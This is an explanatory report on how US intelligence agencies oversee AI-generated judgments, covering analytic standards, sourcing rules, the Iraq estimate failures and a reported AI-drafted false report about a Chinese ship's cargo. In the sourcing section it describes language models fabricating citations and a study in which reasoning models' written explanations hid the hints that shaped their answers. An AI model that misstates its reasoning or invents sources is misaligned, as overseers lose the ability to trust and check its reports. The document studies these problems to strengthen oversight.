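# Overseeing AI-generated judgments in intelligence analysis and surveillance agencies

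## What do intelligence agencies produce, and where do machines now make judgments?

Intelligence agencies gather information, much of it secret, about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects. They work out what it means and pass the result to policymakers or military commanders. *How the IC Works*, the US government's guide to its intelligence community (IC), lists 18 organisations that do this work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and writes assessments for policymakers. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications and other electronic signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets imagery and maps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the community.

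These agencies now use AI, sometimes for work well beyond clerical help. A program makes a judgment when it ranks intercepted messages by importance, labels a shape in a satellite photograph as a missile launcher, or drafts the conclusion of a report. Any such ranking, identification, flag or conclusion is an AI-generated judgment, even if a person edits it afterwards. Intelligence oversight developed around judgments made by people who could be asked to explain them, and it is still unclear how well it works when software makes the judgments.

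People who read intelligence rely on someone else's judgment, with or without AI. *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers' delegation of "their senses and sense-making". Policymakers and military planners cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect an enemy's missiles themselves, so they rely on sources recruited by case officers and on satellite photographs. An analyst who hands part of the sense-making to an AI system delegates it a second time, possibly without the policymaker's knowledge.

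### From an intercept to a briefing

The intelligence cycle is the standard account of how agencies produce a report. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* divides the process slightly differently, and critics have long objected that real work is much more chaotic than the cycle. The sequence is still good enough for following a single report, here an invented one, from start to finish.

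Suppose White House officials want to know whether a country is importing equipment for enriching uranium. The agencies use that question to decide what to collect. The NSA intercepts email between a shipping agent and a customer, along with many unrelated messages. A CIA source at the port supplies a cargo list, and a satellite photographs the dock. The email is still raw data, meaning collected material that nobody has yet reviewed and stripped of protected information, such as the name of an American mentioned in it.

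The next step is processing, in which somebody has to pick the shipping agent's email out of the collected material. A linguist translates it and finds a word that could mean either a laboratory centrifuge or the kind that enriches uranium. An NSA analyst then writes a short report on what the email contained, masks the American's name, and sends the report to other agencies. The report is more than raw data but is not finished intelligence, because it covers only what one intercept contained and does not answer the larger question.

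Finished intelligence interprets collected information for policymakers or commanders. To produce it, an analyst at the CIA compares the email with the cargo list, the photographs and public trade records, and considers what else might explain the shipment, such as a hospital order. The analyst then drafts an assessment of how likely the equipment is to be for enrichment and how strong the evidence is. Colleagues and supervisors criticise the draft, using the analytic standards in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203, before it goes to its readers. The law defines those readers, whom ODNI lists as the president, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders, and Congress.

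The CIA describes the cycle as "a system of checks and balances", and the centrifuge report fits that description. The linguist, the NSA analyst, the CIA analyst and the supervisor are four different people, and any of them might notice that the whole case depends on one ambiguous word. When one program does several of these jobs, or one analyst does them all with software's help, there are fewer chances to notice the problem.

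### Classifiers and language models

Most of the uses that agencies have described in public rest on one of two kinds of AI.

A classifier sorts things into categories. People first label a large set of examples, such as photographs marked by whether they show an aircraft. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, told reporters that such labelling is "the essence of ML [machine learning] for computer vision" (Defense One, 2024). Training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Given a new photograph, the model produces a score for each category, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag.

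The choice of threshold matters a lot when an agency is looking for something rare. Suppose 100 of a million intercepted messages are important, and a classifier flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It produces 90 correct flags and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99 percent of the flagged messages are irrelevant. It also misses ten important messages, which probably nobody will look at. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the misses.

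A classifier also works best on material that resembles its training examples. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of face-recognition software trained only on people with a certain hair type or skin colour. On other faces, the algorithm "will behave in unpredictable ways". This is a problem for intelligence agencies because the people they most want to find have good reason to act in new ways.

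A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Training on a very large body of writing sets those probabilities, and further training shifts them towards answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Current models built this way can translate, summarise and work through long technical problems.

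A language model does not check whether a sentence is true as it generates each token. A true statement about a ship's cargo and a false one may be about equally probable continuations, and the model writes both in the same confident tone. An interviewee discussing the CIA's use of AI with Fortune (2024) called these systems "probabilistic in nature" and prone to fabrication. The interviewee compared them to a drunk friend at a bar, who can help someone break out of conventional thinking but is no use for designing an aeroplane.

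Models have become far more accurate since 2024. Developers also connect them to search tools and document stores so that answers can draw on real sources. This reduces errors, but a model can still summarize accurate documents incorrectly. Hesitation or muddled writing sometimes reveals that a human author's argument is weak, but a language model can write fluently whether or not its argument is sound.

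### Where machine judgment enters

Software can take over judgment at three stages of producing a report: choosing what a person sees, stating what an item is or means, and writing the conclusions.

The argument for letting software choose what a person sees is the quantity of data. David Imbordino, who heads the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a Washington conference on 8 September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" and that the agency was looking at how AI could let it "triage so much more". According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, Imbordino expected that analysts would in the near future evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than with current methods, which can take days or weeks. His remarks were mostly about future uses, but the CIA was already using machines to sort material two years earlier. Ewbank (2024), in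 a paper for the Aspen Institute, listed content triage, translation and transcription among the agency's uses of AI. The paper's main example was Osiris, a language-model tool that the CIA built for the entire intelligence community.

An analyst can discard a message that was wrongly flagged, but if an important message is never flagged, the error is hard to find because neither the analyst nor their supervisor sees the message.

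Maven, an NGA system that analyses imagery, must classify objects before it can select what analysts should look at. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence) credits Maven with locating objects faster and with directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity in near real-time". NGA also reports that Maven has produced models that match or exceed human accuracy at detection, classification and tracking, but this is the agency's assessment of its own system. Translation also involves deciding what an item is, although officials tend to mention it alongside routine data processing. For example, the person or machine that translates the shipping agent's email decides which kind of centrifuge it is about.

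NGA has also let software write and send out products by itself. Before the CIA disclosed anything similar, Whitworth told a conference that the agency had adopted a template that puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" on every such product. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth said that "no human hands" take part in that template or that dissemination. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 agencies to apply such a warning label routinely. A commander who sees the label knows how the product was made, though the label does not make the product more accurate.

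The most serious known failure involved an intelligence report that looked like any other. Everything public about it comes from the press and from anonymous sources. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes how the report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

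*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays an account from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

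One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had not responded when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

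If the account is right, software both identified the cargo and wrote the conclusion, and only one analyst was involved, compared with several people for the centrifuge report. The analysis apparently passed as a conventional product because it used the familiar format. People caught the error by going back to the evidence, but only after the aircraft had taken off. The next analyst might not work under the same safeguards, because Schuler relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

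### The CIA's machine-written report

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, spoke on 9 April 2026 at a Washington event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. He disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises reporting by Politico, lists data processing and language translation among the areas the projects covered. The report must have been a first only for the CIA, given what NGA was already sending out.

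Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the report. Defense One says the agency used AI to "generate" it, while The Decoder uses the phrase "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that the report was written "without human involvement". All three paraphrase Ellis on this point instead of quoting the announcement. It is fair to infer that no human drafted the text, but Ellis's quoted remarks do not support the much bigger claim that no human set the task, chose the source material or approved the result.

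The type of report is also unclear. *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a consultant's account of the speech on Legal Tech Monitor, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. If so, the software may have written up what a source had provided, a more modest task than producing finished intelligence. But this detail comes from a single enthusiastic blog post, and the news coverage does not confirm it.

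The accounts of the speech omit most of what an overseer would want to know. They do not identify the report's subject, its readership, or the model used, and they include no evaluation of the report's accuracy. They also omit whether an officer reviewed the text before it went out, whether readers knew a machine had written it, and whether anyone acted on it.

The CIA intends to have what Ellis called AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years, Semafor reported. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said of the technology, but it would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". It would also flag trends for analysts to review, and people would stay in the process, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Ellis expected the agency to treat AI as an "autonomous mission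 partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking. Key judgments are the short set of conclusions at the head of an assessment, and a busy reader may read nothing else. An analyst who writes them from scratch has to decide what the evidence supports, while one who starts with a competent draft has to decide whether to disagree with it, which is easier to rush late in the day. Checking drafts against the standards looks like a safer use of software, which does not tire and could catch an undescribed source that an editor had missed. The check would be less valuable if the same model had written the draft, because whatever caused an error in the text could also cause the model to miss it.

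In a speech in June, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, said that the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", and that it had to act without waiting for a risk-free approach. He also said that "only people can decide which path to follow", and Ellis gave a similar assurance about important decisions. Both assurances apply most easily to choices about what to do, but the coworkers would be used earlier, on the question of what is true.

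NSA officials also promise human control. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August 2026 that model output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", ExecutiveGov reported. He said the purpose was complete compliance with the law. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* likewise reports that NSA staff give final approval so that AI systems comply with laws and regulations. According to Kosiba, the agency has used AI for decades and does not mean to replace its analysts. Legal compliance matters a great deal where Americans' communications are concerned, but a model's answer can be wrong even when the search behind it was lawful.

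Beyond these statements, little is public about how the agencies use AI. The ACLU of Florida, a civil-liberties group, notes that the NSA uses it to help gather information on foreign governments, support its linguists, search networks for cyber threats and monitor its own analysts at work. The group complains that the public knows little more than this. Nover's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* describes a chatbot for CIA analysts that the agency had reportedly spent two years developing by January 2025. None of these accounts gives error rates or the number of finished reports that contain machine-written conclusions.

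### The layers of oversight

Several groups are supposed to see more than the public does. Supervisors review analysts' work before it leaves the office. Agency rules limit what staff may do with data and software. These rules now include ICD 505, the intelligence community's directive on AI, and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security agencies. Inspectors general, who work inside the agencies but also report to Congress, investigate waste, abuse and lawbreaking. Courts, above all the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, rule on whether surveillance is lawful. That court still oversees existing authorisations under Section 702, the lapsed law on warrantless collection of foreigners' communications from US providers. Legislatures write the laws, control funding and question officials, often in closed sessions. Independent boards, such as the US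 Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, examine how whole programmes affect people's rights.

Few of these overseers would look at the same AI-generated judgment. The surveillance court reviews an agency's authority to collect and search, but does not decide whether a report about a ship's cargo is true. A supervisor helps decide that, but works from the draft and its attached sources, and so is unlikely to notice a message that a classifier ranked too low for anyone to read.

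## Why do the US analytic standards exist, and how are they enforced?

US intelligence agencies have shared a single set of written analytic standards only since 2007. They have one mainly because of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. A National Intelligence Estimate is the intelligence community's most authoritative written judgment on a subject. Members of Congress asked for this one while considering whether to authorise a war, and most of its main conclusions turned out to be false.

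### What went wrong over Iraq

Officials produced the estimate in less than three weeks, starting from passages in older papers, and skipped the usual review by outside experts. They concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons and had mobile factories for biological ones. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that almost none of this was true. A presidential panel, the WMD Commission, then examined how the agencies had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called them "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about these weapons. The agencies were right, however, that some of Iraq's missiles could fly farther than the United Nations allowed.

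The claim about mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human-intelligence service passed on almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to establish whether he was truthful. An official there told the WMD Commission that the service was just a "conduit" and that validating a source was the analysts' job. The analysts checked only whether his story was technically plausible and fitted earlier intelligence. It passed because his descriptions were detailed and made engineering sense, but a competent liar's descriptions would have passed too. Language models produce that kind of detail easily, so plausibility is an even weaker test of a machine-written claim.

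American intelligence had warnings about Curveball. An American officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he seemed badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although the foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. By early 2001 that service was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he had said. CIA analysts knew about these doubts but continued to trust him, and the agency kept some of the information from analysts elsewhere.

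Three other sources, with one report each, seemed to back Curveball up. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but it never recalled his report, and analysts were using the report again by July. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reporting until May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

The agencies also became more certain than their evidence justified. In December 2000 they attributed the claim about biological agents to a single source and cautioned that they could not confirm it. By October 2002 they were telling readers that Iraq "has" biological weapons, though Curveball was still the main source for the mobile factories. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found in its 2004 report, *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, that most of the major key judgments either overstated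 the underlying reporting or were not supported by it.

Committee staff traced part of this to a habit they called layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another and leave out the uncertainty in the earlier ones. Analysts took the presence of a certain type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons activity. From that they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons, and then that it had resumed production and added to its stockpile. If each of the three inferences had a 70 percent chance of being right when the one before it was right, the final judgment would have only about a 34 percent chance, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would not know that.

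All this rested on the assumption that Iraq, which had hidden weapons before 1991, was hiding them again. Analysts attributed the lack of firm evidence to good concealment. Almost nobody tested the assumption, and the committee found that nobody had used the community's formal methods for challenging it, such as appointing a devil's advocate. The WMD Commission thought the assumption itself was reasonable. It said that if analysts had openly argued from Iraq's past conduct, they would still have been wrong, but the estimate would have been "far more defensible". Instead, they presented the assumption alongside secret reporting that looked like proof but was nearly worthless.

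Long after the estimate's conclusions had begun to prove wrong, one of its main drafters told the commission that it still deserved an "A". The commissioners took this to mean that the estimate had met the intelligence community's own standards, and concluded that those standards were the problem.

Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, though the commissioners thought the working environment discouraged scepticism. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reviews the work of scholars who put more of the blame on policymakers and agency politics than on analysis. For example, a CIA manager wrote back to the officer who had met Curveball that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or had not said. If these scholars are right, better analytic standards could have fixed only part of what went wrong.

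### The 2004 law and ICD 203

Before the commission had finished, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004. The act, which also responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001, created ODNI and required it to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective and independent of political considerations. It also required regular reviews of whether analysts described the quality of their sources, expressed uncertainty properly, separated intelligence from their own assumptions and considered alternatives. These requirements correspond closely to the faults in the Iraq estimate.

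In *Benchmarking Best Practices*, a paper from the intelligence community's own university, Bishop (2024) counts those requirements as the first four tradecraft standards. ODNI turned them into a directive, ICD 203, with eight standards in June 2007, and rewrote it with nine in January 2015. An amendment in December 2022 gave the official who hears analysts' complaints a more independent position. A later one made training on the standards annual.

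ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) begins with five general standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes being aware of their own assumptions and considering contrary information. They must keep their judgments independent of political considerations and not shape them to suit a policy or an audience. Their work must arrive in time for readers to act on it, and it should draw on all available relevant intelligence. Fifth, every product must meet nine tradecraft standards, which analysts know by one-word names.

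| Tradecraft standard | What an analytic product should do |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods, following a companion directive, ICD 206 |
| Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of an event in fixed terms, and explain separately how strong the basis for the judgment is |
| Distinguishing | Keep reported information apart from assumptions and judgments |
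| Alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
| Relevance | Address what its readers need to know and what the findings imply for them |
| Logic | Put the main message first and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning |
| Consistency | Explain whether its judgments differ from earlier ones, and why |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the evidence allows, clearly enough for someone to check them later |
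| Visual | Use charts, maps or images where they work better than text |

Under these rules, the Iraq estimate would have had to disclose that its claim about mobile factories depended mainly on one man whom Americans could not question. The rules would not have required analysts to disbelieve him. The sourcing standard gives readers a chance to notice a weak source, but somebody still has to investigate it.

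Some critics argue that good analysts already worked this way before 2004, and others that the standards are too broad and commonsensical to teach anyone anything. Bishop reports that many critics still think the standards are better than what came before, and describes them as raising the community's "collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". That seems about right for rules that mostly govern what a report must disclose. Bishop also reports that products have scored steadily better over the years, although the evaluators work for ODNI and the agencies.

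### Who enforces the standards

The head of each agency must ensure that its products meet the standards. Each agency evaluates its own products and reports to ODNI every year. ODNI runs a second review across the community, choosing particular subjects or regions each year, and sends its findings to Congress. It also surveys analysts and managers about their work every year.

ODNI has not published the manual for its review. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes a 26-page document that tells raters how to score a report on each tradecraft standard, usually from 0 for poor to 3 for excellent. Two raters discuss the report and agree on its scores, then a third checks the result. The raters also write comments explaining their scores, which go into a database.

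ODNI scores only a sample of reports, and only after publication, so the scoring cannot stop a bad report from going out. Scoring the report about the Chinese ship's cargo a few months later would not have helped the people preparing to board. The directive also sets no penalty for a low score. The results are used mainly for training, and ODNI circulates each year's best products as models. It has also printed tens of thousands of laminated cards that list the standards, for analysts to wear on lanyards.

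Supervisors and editors do some of the checking earlier, when they read the draft. Bishop describes editors at NGA who labelled each of their changes with the standard it served. The editors thought this might make analysts more willing to accept corrections, but Bishop gives no test results. Supervisors vary in how closely they read. At the time of the Iraq estimate, the managers who approved products often did not look at the raw intelligence, and CIA managers said they mostly just edited the work of senior analysts. A supervisor used to trusting an experienced colleague's prose may well trust a polished machine draft in the same way.

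An analyst who thinks a product breaks the standards can complain to ODNI's analytic ombuds, a senior official who holds no other post at ODNI. Analysts at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they fear that doing so would compromise their confidentiality. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry, but the directive does not give the office power to withdraw a report.

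The standards may also be weakest where a quick mistake would do the most harm. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that Army intelligence had failed to adopt them because of a common belief that they suit only strategic analysis for senior leaders. The analyst behind the report on the ship worked at the military's Special Operations Command, which is not one of the 18 organisations in the intelligence community, so it is unclear whether ICD 203 applied to that report.

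### Would two raters give the same score?

Scoring reports can enforce the standards only if the scores depend more on the report than on who reads it. Nobody had published a test of this before 2017, when the SWARM Project, an Australian research group that included van Gelder, began to study it.

The researchers recruited 15 people who had experience marking essays and who held, or were studying for, research degrees in the humanities or arts. After two hours of training on ODNI's rating scale, each person scored the same 64 reports over four working days, without discussing them. The reports answered four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. The researchers left out the consistency standard because there was no earlier analysis to compare the reports with.

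The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. At 1, every rater gives a report the same score. Near 0, the score depends almost entirely on who read it. The figure for a single rater was 0.37, which counts as poor. Averaging the scores of two raters raised it to 0.50, averaging three raised it to 0.61, which barely counts as good, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness tends to cancel out another's leniency. Dropping the standard on visual information helped almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Three raters reached 0.76 without it, and six reached 0.77 with it.

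ODNI's procedure also uses three people, although they discuss and check scores instead of averaging independent ones. Van Gelder finds grounds for "cautious optimism" here but notes that outsiders do not know how reliable the method is on real intelligence products. Real problems are messier than the invented ones. Professional raters might do better than newcomers with two hours' training, or they might have firmer habits of their own. The result is still a good reason not to rely on one person's score, including that of a busy supervisor, who usually reviews alone.

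Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. In the same experiment, raters complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. To score whether a report separates information from assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are, which is much harder than looking for a paragraph labelled "assumptions". Van Gelder concludes that tired or bored raters may reward the appearance of good analysis. This weakness matters more with AI, because a language model can easily supply the right headings, the approved terms for likelihood and a paragraph on alternatives.

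Marcoci and colleagues got somewhat more encouraging results when they compared untrained raters with raters who had a little training, and checked both against experts who had helped to develop the test problems. Even the untrained raters' scores matched the experts' moderately well, and basic training substantially improved both that match and the raters' agreement with each other. The results also changed significantly with the method for combining the nine scores into one. The method matters because simply adding the scores lets a report with terrible logic earn a high total by doing well on everything else, including charts.

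Neither experiment tested whether reports with high scores are more often right. Even the accuracy standard may not measure that. It has three levels instead of numbers, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how plainly a report states its judgments. A flat statement that a ship is carrying nuclear components would presumably do well on this scale even if it were false. The design is understandable, since raters often cannot know how events will turn out.

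### Independence and the Venezuela assessment

A dispute in 2025 tested the standard on political independence. That March, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century wartime law, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. In his proclamation, he asserted that the gang was acting at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The National Intelligence Council, the ODNI body that produces National Intelligence Estimates, judged in a memorandum of 7 April that Maduro's government was probably not cooperating with the gang as a matter of policy and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly dissented because they believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

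The memorandum became public in early May. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Gabbard's office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of the intelligence community, and officials said whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias. Critics, including Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, saw the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome conclusion. Himes warned that without evidence to justify them, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president.

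Emails that came out later that month strengthened the critics' case. In them, Joe Kent, then Gabbard's acting chief of staff, asked for the council's work on the subject to be rewritten so that opponents could not use it against Gabbard or the president. Gabbard's supporters said Kent had only wanted fuller context. The council kept its main conclusion. None of this proves why Gabbard removed the two officials, and the complaints against Collins are not public.

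Each side accused the other of breaking the same standard, and ICD 203 provides no neutral way to settle such a dispute. The ombuds can open an inquiry into politicised analysis, but reports to a deputy of the director whose conduct is in question. The director can also amend the directive. In this case, the people responsible for the conclusion protected it by refusing to change it, and the public knows about the pressure partly because Kent had to put his request to them in writing. If a model had drafted the memorandum, an official could have changed the instructions and run the model again, and perhaps nobody would have been able to refuse.

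### A product with no human author

ICD 203 does not mention AI, and its wording leaves room for argument about how it applies to a report like the one the CIA disclosed in April 2026. The standards apply to "each analytic product", with no exception for text written by software, and the head of the agency must ensure that its products follow them. On this reading, a machine-written assessment must still describe its sources and address alternatives, and the agency head is responsible if it does not.

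Many of the detailed duties, however, assume a human analyst. Analysts must be aware of their own reasoning, and a product should explain "the analyst's confidence" in the basis for a judgment. Under the accuracy standard, the message a reader receives should be the one the analyst "intended to send", but if no person wrote or approved a report, nobody intended its message. An agency could solve this by having a named officer adopt the judgments in every machine-written product, but the directive does not require that.

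An agency could also argue that a product is not "analytic", a term that ODNI does not define in the directive. If the CIA's software only wrote up what a human source had said, the agency could treat the result as raw reporting and therefore outside ICD 203. NGA might make the same argument about an automated product that gives the location of a missile launcher, but a commander may act on that location before any analyst includes it in an assessment.

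*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government intelligence analyst during a Harvard fellowship, proposes amending the standards to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning and evidence. This would settle who is responsible when an analyst works from a machine's draft, but it would not help when a report has no analyst. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief suggests extending the standards to the software itself, so that a product would record the data and prompts that went into it and the reasons for choosing the model. An overseer could then at least see whether someone had changed the prompts to get a more convenient answer.

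The existing enforcement methods would apply unevenly to machine-written reports. Annual training is for people, and software will not bring complaints to the ombuds as an analyst can. Raters can still score the finished text, but good presentation can satisfy that check more easily than the others.

Analysts who write their own assessments may have a similar problem. McMahon notes that the sourcing standard already covers "methodologies", so an analyst could use it to disclose the role of AI. But the analyst may not know that software translated an email or picked it out of thousands of others, and so could not disclose it.

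## Can an AI-written assessment show where its claims come from?

The US sourcing rules exist so that a reader can trace a claim to its evidence. An AI system can write a page of endnotes in seconds, but an endnote does not serve that purpose if the document it cites does not support the claim, or if the claim came from somewhere else.

### What the rules ask for

Two of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203 directly concern where claims come from. The first standard covers sourcing, and ODNI gives examples of what can affect a source's credibility, including the age and completeness of the information, the source's access and motives, and possible deception. The third standard covers separating information from judgment, and it also says that when an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state the assumption explicitly and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

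ICD 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, sets a format for meeting the first standard. Analysts add a numbered endnote, called a source reference citation, whenever the text directly cites a source or a judgment depends on one. The endnote names the originator and date and includes an identifier that lets a reader find the document. It should point to "the most original source" that has the information in usable form. An analyst who learned of an intercepted email from another agency's summary should therefore cite the report on the intercept, not the summary.

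Analysts also write a source descriptor, a short account of what makes a single source strong or weak. For secret sources, they must take the descriptor from the original report, and flag and explain any substantial change. Otherwise "a source with indirect access" could become "a well-placed source" as the information passed from one product to the next. ODNI strongly encourages, but does not require, a source summary statement, in which analysts assess all the sources together and explain which ones matter most to the key judgments and which ones really corroborate or contradict each other.

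In the invented centrifuge report, the endnotes would cite the email and the cargo list. A descriptor might state that the CIA's source at the port had seen the list but not the crates. The summary statement would include the fact that the case depends on the translation of one word, and the text would identify "for enrichment" as the analyst's conclusion rather than the shipping agent's wording.

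ICD 206 applies only to types of product that agencies put on a central list. ODNI's definition of a disseminated analytic product requires that an agency's analytic component created it and that the agency "reviewed or validated" it. A machine-written report that nobody reviewed might fall outside that definition, although it would need the sourcing rules most. In a crisis or a small military operation, an agency can also send a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources within 30 days.

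### Why language models strain these rules

A language model keeps no record of which training documents it learned a claim from. If it writes that a certain port handles most of a country's chemical imports, there may be no document to cite as the source. Human analysts also know things they can no longer source, but when a colleague asks, they can say they are relying on general knowledge. A model asked for a source may cite a plausible document that it did not use, or one that does not exist.

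Developers try to make claims traceable with retrieval-augmented generation. A search program picks relevant passages from a document store and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer that cites them. This is an improvement because a reader can open the passages. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that a sentence matches the passage it cites. For example, the draft might state that a firm bought a centrifuge and cite an intercept showing only that the firm asked the price. Someone who checked only that the intercept existed would miss the mistake. A sentence can also combine a retrieved fact with one from the model's training, so that its endnote supports only part of it.

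In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a U.S. Air Force unit suggests that retrieval-based models may become essential to analysts. It asks, as an open research question, how to verify that the models' output can be traced to its sources, as ICD 203 requires.

Summarising can also make it harder to tell information from judgment. An original report might read "a port employee said he believed the crates held laboratory equipment". A model can shorten this to "the crates held laboratory equipment", which drops both the employee and his doubt. If a second system then summarises the summary, it cannot restore them. Senate staff found the same layering in the Iraq estimate.

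A supervisor could ask the model how it reached its conclusion, but the answer may not describe what happened. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a supervisor should not assume so without testing them.

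If the cited evidence supports a conclusion, it usually matters little that the model's explanation misstates how it got there, because a reader can check the evidence and accept the conclusion anyway. People also invent tidy reasons for what they already believe, and the sourcing rules have never required a record of anyone's thoughts. A misleading explanation does more harm when something outside the endnotes, such as a leading question from the analyst, pushed the model towards its answer.

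### Two reports and one informant

Bad sourcing can do the most damage to a key judgment when reports seem to corroborate each other. Suppose analysts initially think there is a 25 percent chance that the imported equipment is for enrichment. A clerk at the port then tells a CIA officer that it is. The clerk tells the same story to an allied intelligence service, which sends Washington its own report.

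The two reports have different serial numbers, dates and wording. To protect the clerk, one describes "a port employee" and the other "a person with access to shipping records". An AI system drafting the assessment retrieves both, finds that they agree, and writes that two independent sources confirm the purpose of the shipment, although both reports rely on the same clerk.

Suppose the clerk is three times as likely to make this claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent report of that quality then multiplies the odds by three. A probability of 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3, so one report brings the odds to 1 to 1. The second report should change nothing, because it only repeats the clerk, but the system multiplies the odds by three again.

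| Reports counted as independent | Odds | Probability | Term in ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 3 | 25% | Unlikely |
| One | 1 to 1 | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| Two | 3 to 1 | 75% | Likely |
| Three | 9 to 1 | 90% | Very likely |

A policymaker would read that the equipment is "likely" for enrichment when the evidence justifies only "roughly even chance". The draft would probably also express more confidence in its sources, because two services seem to agree. If a third report reached the system by another route, the judgment would rise to "very likely", even though all three reports came from one clerk who might be mistaken or lying.

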